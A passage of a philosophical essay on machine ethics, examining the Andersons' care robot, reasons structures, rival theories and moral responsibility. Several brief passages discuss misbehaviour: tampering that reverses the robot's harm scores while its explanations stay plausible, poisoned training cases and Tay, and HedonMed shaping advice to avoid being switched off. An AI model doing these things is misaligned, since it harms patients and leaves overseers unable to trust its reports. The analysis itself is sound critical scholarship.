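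But two fixed numbers for each act are not always enough. Muñoz combines Horton's case with one by the philosopher Frances Kamm, so that you come across the emergency on your way to a café where you promised to meet a friend. You may keep the promise, or break it to save a life, losing your arms, but you may not break it and do nothing.

Keeping the promise rules out standing there only if the reasons for keeping it exceed the total for standing there. Likewise, saving both rules out saving one only if the reasons for saving both exceed the total for saving one. If the reasons for keeping the promise are at least as strong as those for saving both, keeping the promise also rules out saving one. But you may break a promise to save a life. If the reasons for saving both are stronger, saving both also rules out standing there, so you would have to give up your arms even if you had promised nothing.

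Muñoz concludes that one of the factors has to be comparative. For example, your wish to keep your arms could excuse you from a rescue without excusing you from a walk to the café. The looser ordering still works. It needs only two comparisons: keeping the promise ranks above standing there, and saving both ranks above saving one.

Horton's case also shows that a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. Suppose someone dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other. If permissible acts always ranked above wrong ones, she ought to save neither. Horton avoids this conclusion by arguing that because she is willing to give up her arms for one child, she no longer has an excuse for not saving both, and that if she will not save both, she ought to save one.

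Pummer notes, as Horton does, that on this view nobody ever performs a supererogatory rescue, because anyone willing to make the sacrifice was obliged to. Pummer rejects the rule that puts permissible acts first. In Pummer's example, you can press a button that saves a hundred children but drops you into red-hot coals, or press another that also drops you into the coals but saves the hundred and a further child's foot. You may refuse to press either, but it would be absurd to say that you must let the hundred die if you are not going to save the foot. Pummer thinks that if you are not going to save the foot, you have a *conditional permission* to save the hundred.

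Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and conditional obligation*, build on the idea that "if" narrows the options under consideration. "If you are not going to save both" removes the option of saving both, and saving one child is permissible among the options that remain.

A robot that ranks its actions once and works down the list when one fails can choose a worse act than it needs to. If it is trying to save two children and lists the permissible acts first, its list might read "save both, do nothing, save one". If the way to the second child then collapses, the robot does nothing, although saving the first child is now permissible and better. The robot should rank the remaining actions again when one fails.

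### Reasons that vary with the context

Some choices do not fit any fixed comparison of pairs, however loose. Dietrich and List take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which it is greedy to take the largest piece of cake at a dinner party. You may take the medium piece if there is also a large and a small one. If the large piece has gone, you may not, because the medium piece is now the largest. Whether the small piece ranks above the medium one therefore depends on whether the large piece is available, even though you would not take it.

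If every act belongs to only one situation, a ranking can reproduce any set of verdicts, so it doesn't explain them. This is the problem with redescribing the options so that "taking the medium piece when there is a larger one" is a different act from "taking the medium piece when there isn't".

Dietrich and List propose ranking the reasons instead of the acts. Their *reasons structure* has two parts. A function *N* says which properties matter in each context *K*, where a context includes the list of options and may include the agent. A weighing relation ⊵ then says which sets of properties are at least as weighty as which others. If *N*(*x*, *K*) is the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*, the permissible options are

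$$R(K) = \{x \in K : N(x, K) \trianglerighteq N(y, K) \text{ for every } y \in K\}.$$

Here *x* ∈ *K* means that *x* is available in *K*. The ranking of properties stays fixed, but an option can gain or lose a property as the context changes. For example, the medium piece has the property "polite" only when a larger piece is available.

The same idea accounts for the ban on killing. Dietrich and List use Williams's story of Jim, who can kill one innocent person to stop an army captain from killing ten. The relevant property is "involves killing by the person choosing". When Jim is choosing, his shooting the one has this property and the captain's shooting the ten does not. The captain's shooting the ten has it only when the captain is choosing.

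We can model Horton's case with just the property "lets someone die whom you could have saved without further sacrifice". Saving one child has this property only when you could save both. Doing nothing never has it, because you would lose your arms in any rescue. If acts without this property outweigh acts with it, all of Horton's verdicts follow.

A reasons structure can even remove a cycle. In an example that Dietrich and List base on the philosopher Larry Temkin's work, you can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. The total welfare from these options is 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. By total welfare, saving the 10,000 ranks above curing the young person, and saving the billions ranks above saving the 10,000. But it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a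 very slight impairment, so curing the young person ranks above saving the billions, which completes the cycle.

Dietrich and List treat "disrespectful" as a property that helping the billions has only when you could cure the young person instead. Any option without this property outranks any option with it, and options that are alike in this respect are ranked by welfare. This ranking is transitive and gives all three verdicts. When all three options are available, helping the 10,000 people ranks highest.

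The same method works for the patient with the sore hip. Under the robot's clauses, resting is preferable to stretching, stretching to walking, and walking to resting. We can give resting the property "much less active than she could be" whenever walking is available, and rank resting without this property first, then stretching, then walking, then resting with it. This ranking preserves the preference between each pair of options, and when all three are available, the robot suggests that she stretch.

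I find this less convincing than the treatment of Horton's case, where the extra option means that a child dies for no reason. The possibility of walking does not make the patient's afternoon of rest any worse. Yet if the hospital forbids robots to press patients to walk, this robot switches from suggesting a stretch to letting her rest, even though her hip has not changed.

A designer who can invent properties freely can fit any set of verdicts. Dietrich and List acknowledge this and note that properties such as "being this option in this context" would make their method empty. They recommend deciding which properties are eligible before looking for a structure that fits the verdicts.

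The value driven agent could adopt the method if its decision tree received the list of available actions as well as the perceptions. Its scores could then change when an action became unavailable. GenEth, the program that learns the principle, would be harder to adapt because the ethicist it learns from judges two actions at a time and would never see a case in which a third option changes the verdict.

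## Whose judgement the ordering expresses, and whether the machine is a moral agent

Somebody has to decide that notifying the overseer scores −2 for autonomy. An ethicist did this for the Andersons' robot. The Andersons defend this arrangement by arguing that ethicists agree about the relevant features and the right action in many of the cases that machines will face. In their view, machines should leave the other cases to people, so they need only principles drawn from the agreed cases.

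Anderson and Anderson offer this partly as an answer to relativists, who think that value judgements hold only relative to a society or a person. They also expect disagreements between ethicists to be useful, because GenEth shows whether the dispute is over which features are present, to what degree, or how much each one matters.

### How far ethicists agree

The method needs agreement about scores as well as verdicts, and agreement about scores is harder to get. In one of the Andersons' examples, which is among the simplest cases the robot will face, a patient declines a drug that would only make her a little more comfortable, and notifying the overseer counts as a violation of her autonomy. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, deny that it violates her autonomy. In the book by Buchanan and Brock on which the Andersons relied, they found no justification for the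 judgement except Buchanan and Brock's own opinion.

The evidence that ethicists agree about verdicts is also thin. In the Ethical Turing Test, the four ethicists from outside the project split evenly on six of the 28 questions. Even if ethicists were unanimous about the training cases, the robot's principle and decision tree would both still extrapolate to cases that no ethicist has judged. Ethicists might disagree about some of those cases, and the clauses contain no information about this. Anderson and Anderson suggest giving each clause a degree of certainty, based perhaps on the size of the majority behind its training cases. That would flag a clause with narrow support, but not a unanimous clause that the robot applies to a situation nobody considered.

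The Andersons rely on ethicists rather than patients or the public because they believe that long thought about ethics produces expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of dilemmas. Hooker and Kim reply that professionals' intuitions differ little from other people's. Their evidence is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave in line with their own beliefs.

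A better reason for doubt is that experts in one place may agree and still differ from the people their robot looks after. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) warn of "cultural imperialism", in which the ethics of the society that supplies a machine shapes its behaviour, which in turn influences the ethics of the society that uses it. They suggest that the user of a care robot could choose among a few preset options, for example for more or less privacy, and Dennis and Fisher likewise discuss systems that adapt to their users' values. But many users will keep the default, as Charisi and colleagues recognise, so whoever sets it will still make most of the decisions.

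### When the machine cannot stand aside

Tolmeijer and colleagues object to keeping machines out of disputed decisions because a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, as the debate about passive euthanasia shows. Hooker and Kim make the same objection. A robot alone with a patient who refuses her dose will either intervene or not, and either choice affects her.

The Andersons' answer, given in a joint reply to critics of the field, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), is to keep a human in the loop. This works if the machine can consult a person without prejudging the issue. When a patient refuses medication, it can't, because calling the nurse is the action in dispute. An ethicist who thinks the robot should respect the refusal will not accept "when in doubt, notify" as a neutral policy. In a car, there may be no time to consult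 anybody. Ben Byford, another contributor to the reply, cites research that casts doubt on whether passengers will stay alert, and thinks it may be safer never to hand control back to them at short notice.

The Andersons' restriction makes more sense as a limit on which jobs to give to machines. If ethicists disagree about a large share of the decisions in some job, a person should do that job. But this gives up whatever good the machine would have done. Tolmeijer and colleagues, for example, mention the traffic accidents that self-driving cars could prevent.

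A few disputed decisions will remain in almost any job, and somebody has to choose a default for them in advance. In a care home, the patient is often the best person to choose. She could say on arrival whether she wants a nurse to be told each time she refuses a vitamin, and the ethicists' disagreement would then matter much less.

### How much protection autonomy gets

Hooker and Kim also think that the Andersons' method handles autonomy badly. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh the total. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough, even though the company does the same thing to the manager in both cases.

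This is a good objection to adding up scores, but the Andersons' clauses do not add them. Under the principle behind MedEthEx, the program that advises health workers, no benefit justifies a loss of more than two degrees of autonomy. If leaving the manager alone scores 2 for autonomy and framing her scores −2, framing her fails every clause, however many shareholders there are.

The care robot's ten clauses are more vulnerable. When a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, MedEthEx's principle favours accepting the refusal, but the care robot's clause 7 would favour overriding it because that prevents more harm.

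The two programs have different actions available, and a 2 for autonomy may not mean the same in both. Still, the same project and method produced both principles, and they differ on whether a fully autonomous refusal is decisive. An ethicist who holds the view behind MedEthEx should add a case like this one to the care robot's training.

### Deriving rules from coherent reasons

Hooker and Kim would rather not rely on intuitions at all, because experiments have found that irrelevant features of a situation can sway moral intuitions. They also find it inconsistent to build machines to avoid human error and then train them on human intuition.

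Their alternative starts from the idea that actions rest on reasons. An action therefore has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which they call an *action plan* and write as *C* ⇒ *A*. If certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for everybody to whom they apply. So the agent has to be able to believe that its reasons would still hold if everybody acted on them. An agent *a* may adopt a plan only if

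$$\Diamond P\big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x))\big),$$

where *P* means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that".

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. His plan fails the test because, if everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock its watches away and he could no longer get away with it.

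An agent must not make a plan pass the test by describing his reasons too narrowly. Suppose an ambulance driver plans to use the siren to get through heavy traffic to an appointment with his boss. Described that way, the plan would pass, because few drivers are ever in exactly that position. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he is in a hurry for something important. The plan then fails, because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver acted on that reason.

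A plan must also not interfere with other people's plans. Suppose you intend to cross the road once no cars are coming. Pulling you back from an empty road interferes with your plan, but pulling you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed doesn't, because you planned to cross only if the road was clear. Among the plans that pass both tests, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe produces at least as much utility as any other, so actions are still ordered by utility once the two tests have ruled some out.

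In the case of the drug that makes a patient slightly more comfortable, Hooker and Kim find that notifying the overseer interferes with nothing the patient plans to do. She may prefer that nobody tell the overseer, but that preference doesn't count as a plan. Hooker and Kim also assume that notifying produces more utility, so their principles imply that the robot should notify, whereas the Andersons conclude that it should not. If notifying would make her lose privileges she plans to use, the robot would need her informed consent first.

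Many people would object to a robot that reports a competent adult for skipping such an unimportant drug. Hooker and Kim could dismiss this objection as another intuition, but their own method also relies on contestable judgements. They say it calls on human judgement "only in matters of fact". Yet they define utility as whatever the agent regards as an end in itself, and what is worth pursuing for its own sake is not a question of fact. They also do not analyse the concept of interference, although the verdict about the patient depends on it.

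Hooker and Kim's account of autonomy has a more serious problem in a care home. They don't count behaviour without a coherent rationale as action, so interfering with it cannot violate anyone's autonomy. This principle would not protect a patient with dementia who pushes the cup away and cannot say why. They allow that coercion may be wrong for other reasons, but a designer would have to add those reasons.

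### One duty instead of seven

A utilitarian can object that the list of duties is unnecessary. Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that people have one overriding duty, and that machines share it because they have the same duties as people. That duty is to *satisfice* expected welfare, which means bringing about enough happiness, though not necessarily the most possible.

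HedonMed is an imagined medical robot, compared here with EthEl, the Andersons' program for medication reminders. At first, HedonMed would respect a patient's wish to skip a dose, because feeling in control of her life is part of her happiness. As the danger grew, it would remind her and eventually tell somebody. EthEl does the same, but HedonMed needs no separate duty of autonomy. When HedonMed lacked the time or information to calculate, it would use rules of thumb that have usually led to good results, and these look much like Ross's duties.

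Lucas and Comstock also accuse the Andersons of begging the question. The Andersons praise Ross's theory for allowing "needed exceptions" to absolute rules, but the two sides disagree about whether those exceptions are justified.

The programs' agreement in the medication case gives little support to either theory. Lucas and Comstock admit that both programs would start from the intuitions of experts, so it would be surprising if they disagreed about a case the experts had already judged. The theories differ on other cases. As Lucas and Comstock read the Andersons, EthEl would never override a fully autonomous decision, whereas HedonMed would do so on the rare occasions when welfare required it. If Peter will die without a medicine that would relieve Paul's small and tolerable pain, HedonMed's theory implies that Peter should get it.

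It is less clear that this theory is satisficing. Lucas and Comstock count a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness". If Paul would otherwise have had the medicine, giving it to Peter seems to fail this condition. By the end of their paper, the machine's one duty is to produce "the greatest good", which is ordinary maximising.

HedonMed's handling of unpopular conclusions is more worrying. If it predicted that everyone would find a decision so inhumane that they would switch the program off, that prediction would count decisively against returning the decision. This is meant to keep HedonMed in line with medical opinion. But a nurse could not tell whether the program's advice came from the welfare calculation or was only what it predicted she would tolerate. The Andersons' robot gives the answer its ranking produces, since the clause it cites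 is the one that decided the comparison.

### Reversing the ordering

Charisi and colleagues think that regulators will need to read a machine's ethical rules to certify it, and that the rules might be written in a standard markup language. They add that the rules will need protection from hackers, because people who can read the rules can also change them.

The care robot shows how small a change could be. In S₁, where the patient has refused her dose, suppose someone reverses the sign of every score for minimising harm and leaves the ten clauses alone. Seeking a task now ranks first instead of warning, so the robot wanders off and leaves her without her medication. To an onlooker this would seem harmless enough. The robot's explanation would also sound impeccable, because it would still cite clause 7 and the prevention of harm. (Reversing the whole ranking would do less damage in this situation.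 The robot would perform the action that used to come last, which is to remind her again.)

Charisi and colleagues distinguish between corrupting an existing system and building an unethical one from the start. An attacker can corrupt a system without touching its code. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to make offensive statements. Misleading descriptions of cases can similarly lead a learning system to bad conclusions. For GenEth, the equivalent would be false verdicts among the training cases. Charisi and colleagues expect attempts at deliberately harmful design from, among others, armies, governments, companies seeking a monopoly, criminals who want a machine to take the risk for them, and unethical safety researchers who want to justify their funding.

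Explicit ethics adds a danger because an attacker can repurpose a well-meant machine's estimate of what would hurt people, though someone building a harmful machine from scratch does not need a table of duties. But tampering is easier to find in ten clauses and a decision tree than in a system whose rules nobody can read. A hospital could regularly compare the robot's choices in all 1,024 situations with a list that the ethicist has approved. It should keep the list and run the comparison outside the robot, where the same attacker can't alter them.

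### Acting for the right reasons

Calling the robot a moral agent could mean that its choices match good judgement, that it acts for the right reasons, or that people can hold it responsible. These claims need separate arguments. The formal definition of a value driven agent doesn't include consciousness, intentions or free will. It doesn't guarantee good choices either, because the robot with the reversed harm scores also satisfies it. Whether the robot chooses well depends on its particular scores and clauses, and the evidence that it does is the agreement of ethicists.

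The best-known argument about reasons concerns autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if their moral decisions were as good as ours, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who may obey the rules of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, such as the weapons making far fewer mistakes than soldiers. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) describes another of their objections, that no set of rules can capture the moral judgement a weapon would need. This objection resembles Dancy's case against principles.

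The care robot does not act for moral reasons in the sense that Purves and his co-authors require. If a programmer renamed the column "minimise harm" as "minimise noise" and left the numbers alone, the robot would behave the same way. The word "harm" matters to the ethicist who chose the scores and to the nurse who reads the explanation, but the calculation does not use it. Charisi and colleagues likewise say that people can behave ethically because they choose to, while a machine's motivation comes entirely from designers, users and regulators.

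How much this matters depends on the alternative. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. A weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason may be preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. The reply is stronger for a care robot, which does not normally decide whether someone dies. A patient benefits from getting her medication on time, whatever the reason for the reminder. She loses something if the robot replaces a nurse who would have cared about her, but giving the robot a better principle would not restore that.

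### Whether the job needs a moral agent

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, ask why anyone should build such machines. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in the first position, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, helps with decisions about life and death, but the human operator makes them.

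Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the argument that machines need ethics to avoid hurting people. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and we keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. These measures make technology safe, but safety is only a part of morality. Calling a robot "moral" may also mislead a patient into believing that it cares about her. They conclude that the development of commercial moral agents should stop until machine ethicists give better reasons for it.

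The Andersons reply that autonomous machines are already on the way and that their actions will have ethical significance, whether or not anyone calls the machines moral agents. Fabio Fossa, in the same collection, adds that if a person needs moral judgement to do a job, an autonomous machine given the whole job takes on the moral role too.

The care robot's value depends largely on how often a simpler device would do. A dispenser with a timer needs no table of duties, and its designer can explain it in a sentence. It treats every missed dose alike unless someone sets different delays, but the published robot does not record how much a dose matters either. Unlike the dispenser, the robot can weigh a missed dose against a flat battery or a patient who has not moved for hours. If a nurse is always nearby, the robot could show her its ranking and let her decide, as Corti does with its warnings.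 The case for letting it act alone is strongest where there are too few nurses, but mistakes are also likely to go unnoticed for longest there.

### Who takes the blame

The Andersons say that their machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and so are not full ethical agents in Moor's sense. They regard this as an advantage because they do not want a machine that can choose to act unethically, and they want its designers and builders to take the blame.

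Other definitions lead to a similar result. Tolmeijer and colleagues quote the philosopher Kenneth Himma, for whom a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. The robot can at best do the last of these. For Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, an agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act can be morally assessed, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. On this view, a hospital could hold the robot accountable and repair or retire it without blaming it.

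Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, connect moral agency to the law. They class a machine that calculates the best option from a table of numbers as only an implicit ethical agent, even if it infers the numbers itself, as long as it has no autonomy in doing so. A machine is an explicit agent only if the best theory of its behaviour identifies certain actions as ethical and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of them. They treat an implicit agent that does harm as a defective product, and argue that it makes sense to ask whether the machine itself was at fault only if it is an explicit agent.

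By this standard the care robot is an implicit agent, because its designers can list its choice in every situation. Moor's classification would make it an explicit one. The more the designers prove about the robot, the less it qualifies as an ethical agent. This is odd for a theory of ethics, but it makes sense for liability, since people who can check every choice in advance have little excuse for allowing a bad one.

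The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes a different view of machines that will sometimes err, arguing that useful military robots would have to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. The agent on the bridge already has a simple form of this ability, since it changes its priorities when a judge criticises it, but correcting a machine this way does not settle who owes the patient an apology.

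"The designers and builders" is also a vague answer when several people each did something reasonable. For the patient with the sore hip, the ethicist's verdicts and the programmer's list together determine what the robot does, and both people may not know it. Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box" that records the states of a robot's ethical reasoning before an accident. For this robot, the record would have to include the order of the list, the result of every comparison and the clause the robot cited. The hospital would also need to know who supplied each score and training case, and whose job it was to check for cycles.
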